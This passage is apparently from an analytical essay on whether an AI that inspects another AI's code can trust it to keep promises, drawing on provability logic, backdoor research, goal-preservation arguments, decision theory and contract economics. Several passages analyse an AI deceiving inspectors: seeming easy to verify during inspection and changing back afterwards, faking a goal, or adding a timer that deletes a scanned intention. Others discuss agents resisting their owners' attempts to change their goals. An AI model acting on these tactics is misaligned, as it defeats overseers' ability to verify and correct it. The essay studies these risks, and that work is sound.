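One workaround is to let each successor use a slightly weaker system. Let S₁ be S with an added axiom that S is sound, let S₂ be S₁ with an added axiom that S₁ is sound, and so on. An agent that uses S₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses S₉₉, and the line can continue for 100 handovers. At one handover a month, the line would last a little over eight years, which may be long enough for an inspector waiting for a single delivery.

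Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to construct an endless line of agents in which none falls below a chosen level of reasoning power. He calls the constructions clever but nonstandard.

An outside inspector is in a better position than the counterpart, because it can use a stronger proof system to prove that the counterpart's proof system is sound. But if two AIs inspect each other, at most one can have this advantage. If each could prove the other's proof system sound, each could also prove its own sound, and by Löb's theorem, this is possible only if the system is inconsistent.

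### Attempts to remove the obstacle

Weaver begins with a simpler case, in which a machine may take some action once it has proved a sentence A. Its assistant, which reasons in the same formal system, reports that it has proved A. The machine knows that the assistant makes no mistakes but still cannot act, because it has learned only that A is provable. To act, it would have to go through the assistant's proof line by line.

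The designers could add a rule that lets the machine act if it has established that A is provable, but the rule wouldn't cover cases where the machine has established only that A is either true or provable, and not which. Weaver solves this by adding the term "assertible" to the machine's language. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it. His axioms let the machine infer "A is assertible" from A, but not the reverse, which would create a contradiction. The enlarged system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, and if the machine proves that A is assertible, it may do whatever A would permit.

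This covers both cases, but it lets the machine act without having proved A itself. Weaver shows that if the original axioms are true, the system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. The machine cannot verify that the axioms are true, so its designers have to vouch for them.

An assistant only reports theorems, while a successor also acts. Weaver notes that designers could avoid the harder problem by letting the new agent think but not act. In a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. Such a restriction is useful to an inspector, which may be able to confirm from the code that the update routine cannot access the module that decides whether to cooperate.

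For successors that do act, Weaver gives each agent in an endless line a slightly stricter standard than the one before, and grades these standards with numbers that fall by one each time. Whole numbers would eventually fall below zero, so he uses symbols with no definite value. He admits that this too is nonstandard and doubts that the problem as posed has a standard solution.

Giving agents more freedom to trust their successors can lead to a different failure, which *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* calls the procrastination paradox. Suppose a counterpart has to deliver some goods, and its current version proves that the next version will ensure they are delivered. The current version can then justify waiting. Every later version reasons the same way, so the goods are never delivered.

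*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) replaces proof with probability. It builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The paper defines an agent as trusting another agent, or a later version of itself, if the first would not prefer to modify the second when given the chance.

Demski and colleagues study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which means choosing the action they would have wanted to commit to in advance. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete plan covering every situation. If results depend only on outward behavior, this agent never strictly prefers a plan that includes self-modification, because a plan without it can produce the same behavior and score just as well. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent chooses only once and never has to trust a later decision.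 In another version, the agent decides one situation at a time. Their first proof for this version needs the extra assumption, which they call "bold and unjustifiable", that the agent's separate decisions fit together well. They present all their results as preliminary sketches.

These results would give an inspector only limited reassurance. An agent that doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself may still be indifferent between changing and staying the same, and its owner may want to change it anyway. The assumption that only outward behavior matters also fails when others can read the code. If inspectors cooperate only with programs that are easy to verify, an agent has a reason to become easy to verify before an inspection, and perhaps to change back afterwards.

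### Whether a certified system must stop changing

Gumbau Mezquita argues that a system that is free to keep modifying itself cannot be certified as permanently safe. He represents self-modification as an update rule that takes a program's code and returns the code of its next version. He proves that for certain update rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the update preserves its safety status, meaning that a safe program stays safe and an unsafe one stays unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property.

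He draws two conclusions from this theorem, neither of which follows from it. One is that even if a program is known to be safe now, no algorithm can decide whether its next version will be. The other is that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behavior eventually stops changing, which he takes to exclude any truly general AI.

An example in his paper contradicts the claim about the next version. In the example, a program is "safe" if it gives an answer for every input, and the update deletes every answer except the one for input 0. The update therefore makes every safe program unsafe, so anyone who knows that a program is safe now can predict that its next version will be unsafe. The undecidable question is whether the program is safe now, and he treats the answer as known in his conclusion.

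The counterpart built around M cooperates today, but no general method can decide for every such counterpart whether all its later versions will also cooperate.

Even without a general method for predicting how programs will change, it is possible to prove that a particular program will keep some behavior. For example, a counterpart that sells goods might add a product to its price list every day, using an update routine that can edit the list but not the module that decides whether to deliver. The first version delivers, and each update leaves that module unchanged, so by induction every later version delivers too, even though each one answers some price query differently from the version before. The same update routine might ruin a program with a different layout, but that wouldn't affect this proof. The proof covers only the changes that the counterpart makes to itself, and its owner could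 still replace the whole program.

Gumbau Mezquita concedes part of this point later in the paper. He writes that the theorem may not apply if designers limit self-modification to a small, fixed set of changes, though the program would then lose some capacity for self-improvement. The theorem does not establish how much it would lose.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that systems designed to halt, as Melo and colleagues propose, would not escape the problem. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary logical statement holds in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita infers that nobody can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations. This objection applies to a universal checker, whereas Melo and colleagues want to build particular systems from proven parts. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one fixed finite system can be checked, although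 the check may take impossibly long.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) claims to prove that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways. This result also does not rule out proofs about particular systems whose designers have made them easy to check.

Two smaller results in Gumbau Mezquita's paper are of more practical use to an inspector. In one, about testing, he constructs a series of programs in which version t behaves correctly on test cases 0 to t and wrongly on all others. If the testers add one case for each new version, every version passes all its tests despite being faulty.

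The other concerns delay. If a new version starts work before anyone has finished checking it, an unchecked program is acting in the meantime. An inspector that relies on repeated checks should therefore also require the counterpart to pause after each update until the result is known.

### Why reading the code of a neural network reveals little

The proofs so far concern programs whose code determines what they do. A neural network's code mostly contains instructions for multiplying and adding numbers, and two networks with identical code can behave in opposite ways because their weights differ.

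A tiny network with three weights shows how this works. It decides whether to cooperate by computing

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃

and cooperates if the score is above zero. Here x₁ is 1 if the other side cooperated last time and 0 if it did not, and x₂ is the amount at stake in thousands of dollars. With weights of 2, 0 and −1, the network returns cooperation for cooperation at any stake. If someone changes the second weight to −0.1, it still does so for small sums but defects whenever $10,000 or more is at stake. The code is the same in both cases, and tests with small sums would not reveal the difference.

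With three weights, the inspector can work this out by hand. A large language model has billions, and a single weight rarely has a meaning that anyone can identify. Tegmark and Omohundro consider the inner workings of language models far too messy for easy formal verification.

A network with a fixed size and a limited input always finishes after a known number of steps, so the halting problem does not prevent an inspector from predicting what it will do. The inspector could in principle try every input, but there are too many to try in practice. If a prompt has 1,000 tokens (words or word fragments) from a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible prompts has about 4,700 digits.

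Someone may also have deliberately hidden behavior in the weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant behavior that no efficient examination will find. Audits may still catch hidden behavior that is not protected this way.

Tegmark and Omohundro would avoid the problem by not deploying neural networks in the most powerful systems. In their plan, networks help discover algorithms and proofs, and the final product is ordinary code with a proof attached. They cite seL4, the core of an operating system, as evidence that people can prove things about substantial programs, but they call the effort it took "gargantuan". They expect AI to make such work routine. People would still have to write the specification, and "remains a trustworthy partner"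 is much harder to state formally than "nobody gains access without a valid password".

They also suggest requiring an AI system that nobody can interpret to supply a proof that each action it recommends is safe. A small, ordinary program would check the proof before allowing the action. An inspector could apply the same idea to a single transaction. Suppose a neural network negotiates the price, but a short program holds the goods and releases them once payment arrives. If the network has no access to that program, the inspector can prove, without understanding any of the weights, that the goods will be released after payment. The proof would remain valid if the network's weights or memory changed later, but not if the owner replaced the short program.

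## Philosophical arguments on whether an agent would keep its goals and promises

If the inspector can't prove how the counterpart will change, as is likely with a large neural network, it can still ask whether the counterpart would have a reason to change. Several AI theorists have argued that a rational agent would try to keep its goals as they are. If so, an inspector that can read the counterpart's goals from its code also learns something about its future goals.

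### The argument that agents protect their goals

Suppose a counterpart's final goal, the thing it pursues for its own sake, is to distribute vaccines. If it changed this goal to collecting stamps, its later versions would collect stamps and fewer people would get vaccines. The present version judges the change by its current goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) counted goal protection among the "drives" of advanced AI systems, meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He expected almost all systems to protect their utility functions, but also discussed some exceptions that would want to change theirs.

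In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls an agent's tendency to preserve its goals "goal-content integrity" and considers it in a sense more fundamental than self-preservation. A software agent can copy itself or move to another machine, so it need not care whether any particular copy survives as long as something keeps pursuing its goal. A counterpart with a stable goal might therefore replace most of its code, memories and skills after its code is read and before it delivers what it promised.

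The argument covers only final goals, since an agent routinely revises its instrumental goals as it learns more. Bostrom also lists situations where an agent might change a final goal on purpose. It might delete part of its utility function because storing it takes more resources than it is likely to be worth. It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Or it might want to please or frustrate other agents who care what its goals are.

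The most important exception here arises when others can see an agent's goals. An agent might miss out on good deals because potential partners don't trust it to do its part. Bostrom suggests that it could make keeping its earlier commitments a final goal and let others verify the change. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a counterpart that cares only about points gets 1 against a wary inspector. If it also comes to value keeping its promises, and the inspector can confirm this, it gets 3. The argument for goal preservation then works in the inspector's favor, because the altered counterpart judges any further change by goals that now include keeping its promises. It therefore has a reason not to change back after the inspector has cooperated.

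The new goal also has to be strong enough. Suppose the counterpart values a kept promise at w points. Once the inspector has cooperated, the counterpart keeps its promise if 3 + w > 5, so w must be more than 2. A w of 10 is enough for these payoffs, but if somebody later offers the counterpart 50 points to break its promise, it will accept, even though its goals haven't changed. The inspector should therefore compare w with the largest temptation likely to arise before the delivery.

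The counterpart would do better still if it could pretend to adopt the goal. Suppose the inspector always recognizes a sincere change, detects a pretence with probability d, and defects when it detects one. Pretending then earns 5(1 − d) + d, or 5 − 4d, on average, while sincerity earns 3. Sincerity earns more only if d is above 1/2. A plan to drop the new goal after receiving the payoff also counts as a pretence, so d must include the inspector's chance of discovering such a plan.

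### Three ways of valuing the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the argument for goal preservation holds. In their model, an agent does two things at each step t. It acts on the world, and it chooses the utility function u_{t+1} that its next version will use. A utility function gives each step a score from 0 to 1, and each step counts for less than the one before by a factor γ. The agent calculates the value of an action as

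expected score now + γ × (value of what follows).

Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent, which fill in this formula differently:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes that its present policy, its rule for choosing actions, will make all its later choices.
- A realistic agent uses its present utility function and takes into account that the modified version will make the later choices.

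Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. By typing a certain command instead of a move, it can change its utility function to one that always returns 1. In a simplified version, suppose good play scores 0.6 per move on average, γ is 0.9, and the program can make one last good move as it changes its goal. Its moves after the change would be worthless by the original standard.

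| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal and then only has to stop anyone from changing it back. The ignorant agent is indifferent to changes in its goal and might ruin itself by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. Bill Hibbard had already argued in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent would not modify its utility function, but his agent changed itself only for a strict gain, while the theorem by Everitt and colleagues also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

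All three agents start with the same goal, so an inspector that has identified a counterpart's goal still needs to know how the counterpart values its future. Even for realistic agents, the theorem covers only changes that the agent makes to itself. A realistic agent would resist its owner's attempts to change its goal, which Everitt and colleagues list as a drawback because the owner may have specified the goal wrongly. The inspector would welcome this resistance, but the owner has a good reason to build the counterpart without it. Ordinary learning doesn't count as modification in the model, so a realistic agent may behave quite differently after new experience.

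The proof also assumes that an agent's self-modifications never affect what it observes. This excludes an inspector who reads the agent's code and reacts to it. Without this assumption, a realistic agent may decide that becoming a visible promise-keeper best serves its present goal. Bostrom's exception is therefore compatible with the theorem, which does not cover that situation.

### Whether abandoning a goal is irrational

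Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject the claim that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's goals, from ends-rationality, which is choosing goals for good reasons. The usual argument for goal preservation relies only on means-rationality. But they argue that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it when the resulting failure occurs, so it never fails to take suitable means to a goal it has.

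Southan defended the argument in an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which includes the example of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it. She abandons this goal on Monday night and turns down some cake on Tuesday. She never violates the goal, because no one offers her cake on Monday and she no longer has the goal on Tuesday. Southan claims that dropping a goal breaks no rule of instrumental rationality. He agrees that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and he doesn't predict that AI systems will drop theirs.

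One critic replied that the mistake happens on Monday, before the agent loses the goal. In the critic's example, Marian needs two days to paint a wall blue, but she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. On Monday she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she presses the button, so if she doesn't press it, she neglects a necessary means to her goal.

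The paper already addresses this objection, arguing that a goal is a special kind of means because losing it never makes an agent fail at a goal it still has. The critic replies that the irrationality lies in neglecting the means, whether or not the agent still has the goal when the failure happens. The critic seems right. A woman who wants her children to inherit her house but burns her only will for fun acts irrationally, even though she will be dead and have no goals when the plan fails.

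Other participants traced the disagreement to the formula the agent maximizes. An agent that maximizes the sum of its present valuation, V₀, over future states has a reason to keep its goal. One that maximizes the sum of V_t, its valuation at each time t, resembles the hedonistic agent and would like to switch to an easy goal. Southan replied that his argument doesn't depend on either formula, because abandoning a goal leaves nothing dissatisfied, even if it satisfies nothing. They still disagree about what it means to have a goal. His critics think it includes caring now about what happens later, while he allows for goals that can lapse without loss.

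Southan accepts that an AI might keep its goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality, for instance because its builders made it that way. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that instrumental rationality biases an agent towards preserving its desires, even if those desires are picked at random. This bias makes the counterpart less likely to change its own goals, but the inspector would need to know how much less likely. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models have stable goals at all.

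### Cooperation as an end and as a means

Even if the counterpart's final goals were certain never to change, the inspector would need to know why it cooperates. Suppose a counterpart sells supplies and its only final goal is to maximize its owner's profit. It delivers on time so that the inspector will keep placing monthly orders. When the inspector announces its last order, prompt delivery can no longer lead to future sales, so the counterpart keeps the money and does not deliver. Its code and goals have not changed since the inspection. An inspector that had read why the code cooperates, not just that it does, could have predicted when the cooperation would end.

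A stable goal is a much better basis for trust if the counterpart values cooperation for its own sake or wants the same things as the inspector. Identically worded goals can still conflict. Each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma wants to maximize "my points", but "my" refers to a different player for each. Two systems want the same things only if they rank the same outcomes in the same order.

The overlap need not be complete. Suppose the counterpart values its own points plus λ times the inspector's points. Once the inspector has cooperated, the counterpart gets R + λR from cooperating and T + λS from defecting, so it cooperates if

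λ > (T − R)/(R − S).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, λ has to be above 2/3. If S falls from 0 to −10, λ only has to be above 2/13, because the counterpart gives weight to the greater harm it would do by defecting. Partly shared goals therefore protect the inspector more when a betrayal would do it more harm.

A counterpart that fully shares the inspector's goals may still break a particular promise. Suppose both aim to reduce deaths from malaria, and the inspector pays the counterpart to buy bed nets. An outbreak begins, and the counterpart spends the money on medicine instead because it expects to save more lives that way. The inspector might approve if it trusts the counterpart's judgment. But if it had already hired people to hand out the nets, it would have preferred a counterpart that keeps its promises.

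### The hitchhiker and the toxin

A purely self-interested agent has difficulty making deals in which the other side must act first. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines that his car breaks down in the desert at night. He stops the only other driver and offers a large reward for a lift home, but he can pay only when they arrive. Parfit supposes that he never does what will be worse for him, and that he cannot lie convincingly. He knows that he won't pay once he is home, because paying would then make him worse off. The other driver can tell, and leaves him in the desert.

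Later writers call this case Parfit's hitchhiker. The driver is in the inspector's position and the hitchhiker is in the counterpart's. The driver leaves the hitchhiker behind because he correctly reads that the hitchhiker would not pay once he was safe. A better lie detector wouldn't help the hitchhiker, who needs either some way to bind himself to his promise or a different character.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka published a related puzzle in 1983. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention at midnight, and if you pass, the money will be in your account by morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money. You may not arrange outside incentives, such as a bet that you will drink it.

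Being ill for a day would be worth it for $1 million. But by tomorrow afternoon you will already have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You know this tonight, so it is hard to see how you could intend to drink. Kavka concluded that people cannot form intentions at will, because an intention depends on having reasons for the action itself.

In Kavka's toxin puzzle, the billionaire pays for an intention, so an accurate brain scan at midnight is enough for him. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver who finds a stranded man in the desert needs him to actually pay once they reach town. An AI that reads a counterpart's source code can check roughly what the billionaire's scanner checks, but like the driver, it needs the counterpart to carry out the promised action later.

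A program could pass the scan more easily than a person. At five to midnight, it could write the intention into its code, along with a timer that deletes it in the morning. A scanner that read the whole program would find the timer, but not an owner's plan to delete the intention by hand. If the program didn't know about this plan either, it would be sincere at midnight and still fail to drink. A clear-headed person who sincerely intends to do something has usually considered whether they will still want to do it later. A counterpart's sincerity is weaker evidence that it will follow through, because somebody else can change its intentions.

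### Keeping a promise after the other side has acted

Decision theories disagree about what the hitchhiker should do once he is home. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. He has already been rescued, and paying cannot change that, so he should keep his money. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. It also recommends keeping the money, because he already knows that he was rescued.

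Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed an alternative, functional decision theory, in 2017. It treats a decision as the output of a procedure that may run in more than one place. If the driver predicted the hitchhiker's choice by working through the hitchhiker's decision procedure, that procedure ran once in the desert and runs again at his home. The hitchhiker chooses the output that gives the best results across both runs. "Pay" gets him home at the cost of the reward, and "don't pay" leaves him in the desert, so he pays. For the same reason, an agent following the theory drinks Kavka's toxin if the scanner works by predicting whether the agent will drink it.

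Critics of this theory object that a man who pays once he is safely home gets nothing for his money. Its defenders reply that people who reason this way never get home. The two sides agree about what happens in the story but disagree about whether to judge the single act or the procedure that produces it. Parfit himself thought it can be rational to make yourself into someone who will later act irrationally. The inspector needs to know which procedure the counterpart follows, but it doesn't need to settle which act is rational.

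A counterpart that follows causal decision theory may have a good reason to turn itself into a promise-keeper before the inspection, because doing so causes the inspector to trust it and gets it 3 points instead of 1. If the inspector copies the code on Monday, nothing the counterpart does to itself on Tuesday can affect what the inspector saw. A causal reasoner that hasn't bound itself before the code is copied has no reason to do so afterward on account of that inspection, and once the inspector has paid, it has a reason to defect. The counterpart must also remove its own wish to change back, because if it merely adds an intention and goes on reasoning causally, it will drop the intention when the time comes.

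An agent can also act cooperatively without changing its goals. Bostrom describes an agent that follows evidential decision theory and believes that similar agents exist elsewhere. It might adopt an altruistic goal because its choice would be evidence that the others have done the same. He notes that it could get an equivalent result by choosing, at each moment, to act as if it had that goal. The behavior might look the same for years, but an agent that only acts as if it had the goal does so because of its belief about the others, and it may stop cooperating if it loses that belief.

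### Dispositions that others can partly see

The driver in the hitchhiker case can read the hitchhiker perfectly. David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) considers people who can judge each other's dispositions better than chance but not with certainty, which he called translucency. He compared straightforward maximizers, who always do what is best for themselves at the time, with constrained maximizers, who cooperate with those they expect to cooperate in return, even when they could gain by cheating them.

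Let m be the probability that two constrained maximizers recognize each other and cooperate. Let x be the probability that a constrained maximizer mistakes a straightforward one for its own kind and gets exploited, and let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. In all other cases both sides defect. Gauthier's condition for constrained maximizers to do better, written with the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, is

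m/x > (T − P)/(R − P) + (1 − r)(P − S)/(r(R − P)).

The first term reflects what a cheat can gain from people who trust it, and the second reflects what constrained maximizers lose to cheats.

| Share of constrained maximizers | Ratio m/x needed, payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | Ratio m/x needed, S = −10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 1/10 | 6.5 | 51.5 |

Unseen changes make the condition harder to meet. A counterpart that passes the inspection as a constrained maximizer and then changes will exploit the inspector just as a misread one would. Suppose half the population are constrained maximizers, m is 0.8 and x is 0.2. The ratio of m to x is 4, and the constrained disposition is advantageous. If later changes raise x to 0.4 while m stays the same, the ratio falls to 2 and the disposition is no longer advantageous.

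Many philosophers object that Gauthier shows only that the disposition is useful to have, not that acting on it is rational once the other side has done its part. In 1994 Gauthier proposed a test for the act itself, under which an agent should carry out a plan if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan. The hitchhiker's payment passes, since even after paying he is better off at home than in the desert. Carrying out a threat that did not deter anyone usually fails, because the agent would have been better off never making it. Michael Bratman replied that a man who is already home cannot choose never to have promised, so this comparison has no bearing on what he should do now.

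### Trust that depends on what the counterpart will do

Proponents of functional decision theory say that an agent following it keeps a promise only if doing so affects whether others trust the agent. It defects against someone who would have trusted it anyway, much as PrudentBot defects against unconditional cooperators.

Let a be the probability that the inspector cooperates with a counterpart that will keep its promise, and b the probability that it cooperates with one that won't. When the inspector defects, the counterpart gets 1 point either way. Keeping the promise earns 1 + 2a on average and breaking it earns 1 + 4b, so keeping it pays only if

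a/b > (T − P)/(R − P) = 2.

The first term of Gauthier's condition requires the inspector to be more than twice as likely to trust a counterpart that will keep its promise as to trust one that will break it.

Suppose the inspector cannot fully understand the counterpart's code but cooperates because it puts the chance of betrayal at 1/2, below the mild game's limit of 2/3. That estimate is reasonable for an unknown program, but acting on it means the inspector would trust a counterpart that was going to defect just as readily. So a equals b, and the counterpart has no incentive to keep its promise.

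The inspector can make a and b differ only by reading both the code that will make the decision at the time of delivery and whatever decides whether to rewrite that code first. The counterpart gains from being easy to read, but it would gain more by only seeming so, and any part of a neural network that the inspector cannot interpret makes this possible.

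## Economic theory of contracts that can be changed in secret

An owner who shows an inspector a program and later replaces it is much like a firm that shows a competitor a contract and later rewrites it. Economists have studied the firm's problem since the 1980s, building on Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling pointed out that a player can influence an opponent by signing a contract with someone outside the game. For example, a firm might pay its manager according to sales instead of profits so that competitors, expecting it to produce a lot, cut their own output.

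Like code, a contract with an outside party can settle in advance how somebody will act. It can make a promise credible if the opponent can see it and nobody can change it. Suppose that after the inspector cooperates, the counterpart earns 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the counterpart has signed a contract to pay an outside party 3 points for defecting in that case, defecting earns it only 2, so the inspector can safely cooperate first. The results are less encouraging if the inspector can't see the contract, or if the people who signed it can change it.

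### Hidden contracts that nobody can change

Michael Katz showed in 1991 that contracts the opponent cannot see do not change the Nash equilibrium outcomes of a game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans in which no player gains by changing only its own plan. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium outcome is mutual defection, even if the inspector moves first. If the inspector planned to cooperate, the counterpart's owner would gain by secretly signing a contract that rewards defection, and the inspector can predict this.

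Hidden contracts can still help in some other games, as Koçkesen and Ok (2002) found in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*. In their example, player 1 makes player 2 either a low offer, which gives player 1 $5 and player 2 $1, or a high offer, which gives player 1 $1 and player 2 $5. If player 2 rejects the offer, both get nothing. Player 2 would accept even the low offer, since $1 is better than nothing, so player 1 makes the low offer.

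Now suppose player 2 can hire a delegate to respond to the offer. A tough contract pays the delegate for rejecting a low offer or accepting a high one, while a weak contract pays for accepting either. Player 1 can see that player 2 has hired a delegate but not which contract the delegate signed. Player 1 earns $5 from a low offer if the contract is weak and nothing if it is tough, but earns $1 from a high offer under either contract. Player 1 therefore makes the high offer if the chance of a tough contract is at least 4/5.

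In some equilibria player 2 hires a tough delegate and gets the high offer, and in others player 2 hires nobody. Koçkesen and Ok consider the first kind more reasonable. Player 2 must pay for a delegate, and a weak delegate would do only what player 2 would have done anyway, so player 1 should take the hiring as a sign that the contract is tough. Their argument assumes that nobody renegotiates the contract after the game begins.

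The tough contract works because the delegate never has to carry out the threat in it. Player 1 makes the high offer, the delegate accepts it, and player 2 would have gained nothing by secretly signing the weak contract instead. An inspector in the Prisoner's Dilemma needs the counterpart to keep a promise once the inspector has cooperated, but the counterpart would gain 2 points by secretly signing a different contract. A hidden contract can therefore make some threats credible, but not this promise.

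### Contracts that the signatories can rewrite

Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009) note in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* that a contract is effectively unobservable if its signatories can renegotiate it in secret, at any time and at no cost, because they may have replaced it before the game begins. Showing the contract to the opponent therefore does not prove which contract will apply later.

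They also explain why this removes the contract's strategic effect. A contract changes the outcome of a game only if it would, at some point, make a player do something that would be against the player's interests without the contract. If the game reaches that point, the player and the outside party can increase their combined payoff by dropping the contract, and they can divide the gain. The opponent expects this and ignores the contract, so the outcome is the subgame perfect equilibrium of the original game, in which every player does what is best for it at every point the game could reach.

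The counterpart's promise to pay 3 points for defecting fails in this way. Once the inspector has cooperated, the original contract would leave the counterpart with 3 points for cooperating and the outside party with nothing. The counterpart and the outside party could instead agree to reduce the fine to 1 point. The counterpart would then defect, collect 5 points and pay 1, so both signatories would be better off, with 4 points and 1 point, and the inspector would get nothing.

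The inspector would be safer if the counterpart had to pay the fine to the inspector, because reducing it would then require the inspector's agreement. A fine of 3 points would also leave the inspector no worse off after a betrayal than after cooperation. But somebody outside the counterpart's control would have to collect the fine.

### When a signatory knows too little to agree

Renegotiation can fail if one signatory can't tell whether a proposed change is in its interest. Mathias Dewatripont showed in 1988 that a firm can discourage a competitor from entering its market by signing a contract with a labor union. The union can offer a new contract after the competitor enters, but by then the firm has information that the union lacks. This prevents them from agreeing on the contract that is jointly best for them, so the original contract may still deter the competitor.

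*Competing Vertical Structures* (Caillaud, Jullien and Picard, 1995) studies contracts that two owners announce publicly and can then renegotiate secretly. Each owner's agent plays the game and has private information. According to Gerratana and Koçkesen, whether the announcement still has commitment value depends on two features of the game. The first is whether a player wants to match a rival's increase, as firms often do with prices, or cut back in response, as they often do with output. The second is whether the rival's action helps or harms the player. Neither feature gives an AI that has read its counterpart's code a reason to cooperate in a simultaneous-move Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting is its best reply to either action.

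Gerratana and Koçkesen describe a simpler obstacle to renegotiation, which is that the outside party cannot see what the opponent did. In their bargaining example, player 1 makes a low or a high offer, and player 2 accepts or rejects it. Player 2 gets 1 point for accepting the low offer, 3 for accepting the high one and nothing for rejecting the low one. Without a contract, player 2 would accept either offer, so player 1 makes the low one.

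Before the game, player 2 signs a contract with an outside party who needs an expected payment of at least 1 point to take part. Player 2 agrees to pay 1 point if it accepts the offer and nothing if it rejects it. The example then works as follows:

1. After a low offer, accepting leaves player 2 with 1 − 1 = 0 points and rejecting also leaves it with 0. It is indifferent, and in the equilibrium it rejects.
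2. After a high offer, player 2 accepts and keeps 3 − 1 = 2 points.
3. Player 1 expects a low offer to fail and makes the high one.
4. If player 1 made a low offer anyway, player 2 and the outside party could share 1 point by accepting it. But player 2 would gain only if the outside party took less than 1 point for an acceptance. The outside party cannot see the offer, believes it was high, and refuses to take less.

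Player 2 gets 2 points instead of the 1 it would get without a contract. The contract stays in place because the outside party doesn't know enough to agree to the change. If the outside party could verify player 1's offer, even after the game, the signatories could base payments on the offer and the commitment would fail.

This ignorance doesn't always help. In another of their games, player 2 can offer the outside party a payment higher than the old one no matter what player 1 did. The outside party therefore accepts without knowing player 1's move, and the original contract has no effect.

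The same idea would fail in the Prisoner's Dilemma if an AI developer applied it by giving a second company a key needed for every update and keeping that company from learning whether the inspector has cooperated. Gerratana and Koçkesen prove that contracts of this kind can produce only Nash equilibrium outcomes of the original game, and the Prisoner's Dilemma has only one, mutual defection. If everyone expects the inspector to cooperate, the second company does too, and the developer then gains by updating the AI to defect. The developer can offer the company 1 point for its key and keep 4. A second keyholder protects the inspector only if it would lose something by approving the change.

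| Contract | What it can make credible | Outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma if the inspector moves first |
|---|---|---|
| Visible, and nobody can change it | Threats and promises | Cooperation is possible |
| Hidden, and nobody can change it | Some threats | Mutual defection |
| Visible at first, but the signatories can freely change it in secret | Nothing beyond the original game | Mutual defection |
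| Changeable only with the consent of someone who cannot see the opponent's move | Some threats | Mutual defection |

### Slightly unreliable observation

An inspection can also be wrong about code that never changes. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even a tiny chance of error destroys the advantage of committing first. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this with a game modelled on his example. A leader chooses whether to expand or hold back, and a follower receives a signal about that choice before deciding whether to yield or compete. The leader's payoff comes first:

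| | Follower yields | Follower competes |
|---|---|---|
| Leader expands | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader holds back | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the signal is always right, the leader expands, the follower sees this and yields, and the leader gets 4.80. The outcome changes if the signal is wrong 1% of the time. A follower that is certain the leader will expand will treat any contrary signal as an error and yield anyway. But then the leader could get 6.40 by holding back, so it would not expand. In the only equilibrium where neither player randomizes, the leader holds back and the follower competes, and they get 3.20 and 4.80 respectively. An inspector certain of its counterpart could make the same mistake by dismissing every alarming result as a false alarm.

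*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997), a reply to Bagwell, showed that his conclusion depends on excluding randomized strategies. With a 1% error rate, there is also an equilibrium in which the leader expands 99% of the time. The follower always yields when the signal shows expansion. When the signal shows the leader holding back, it is equally likely to be right or wrong, and the follower yields about 49% of the time. In this equilibrium, the leader averages about 4.78 points, almost as much as with perfect observation. Even at a 10% error rate, the leader averages 4.60.

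Huck and Müller ran an experiment whose results favored van Damme and Hurkens. They divided 120 economics students into three groups, each with 20 leaders and 20 followers. The students played five rounds, with a new partner each time. The table gives the number of leaders who expanded.

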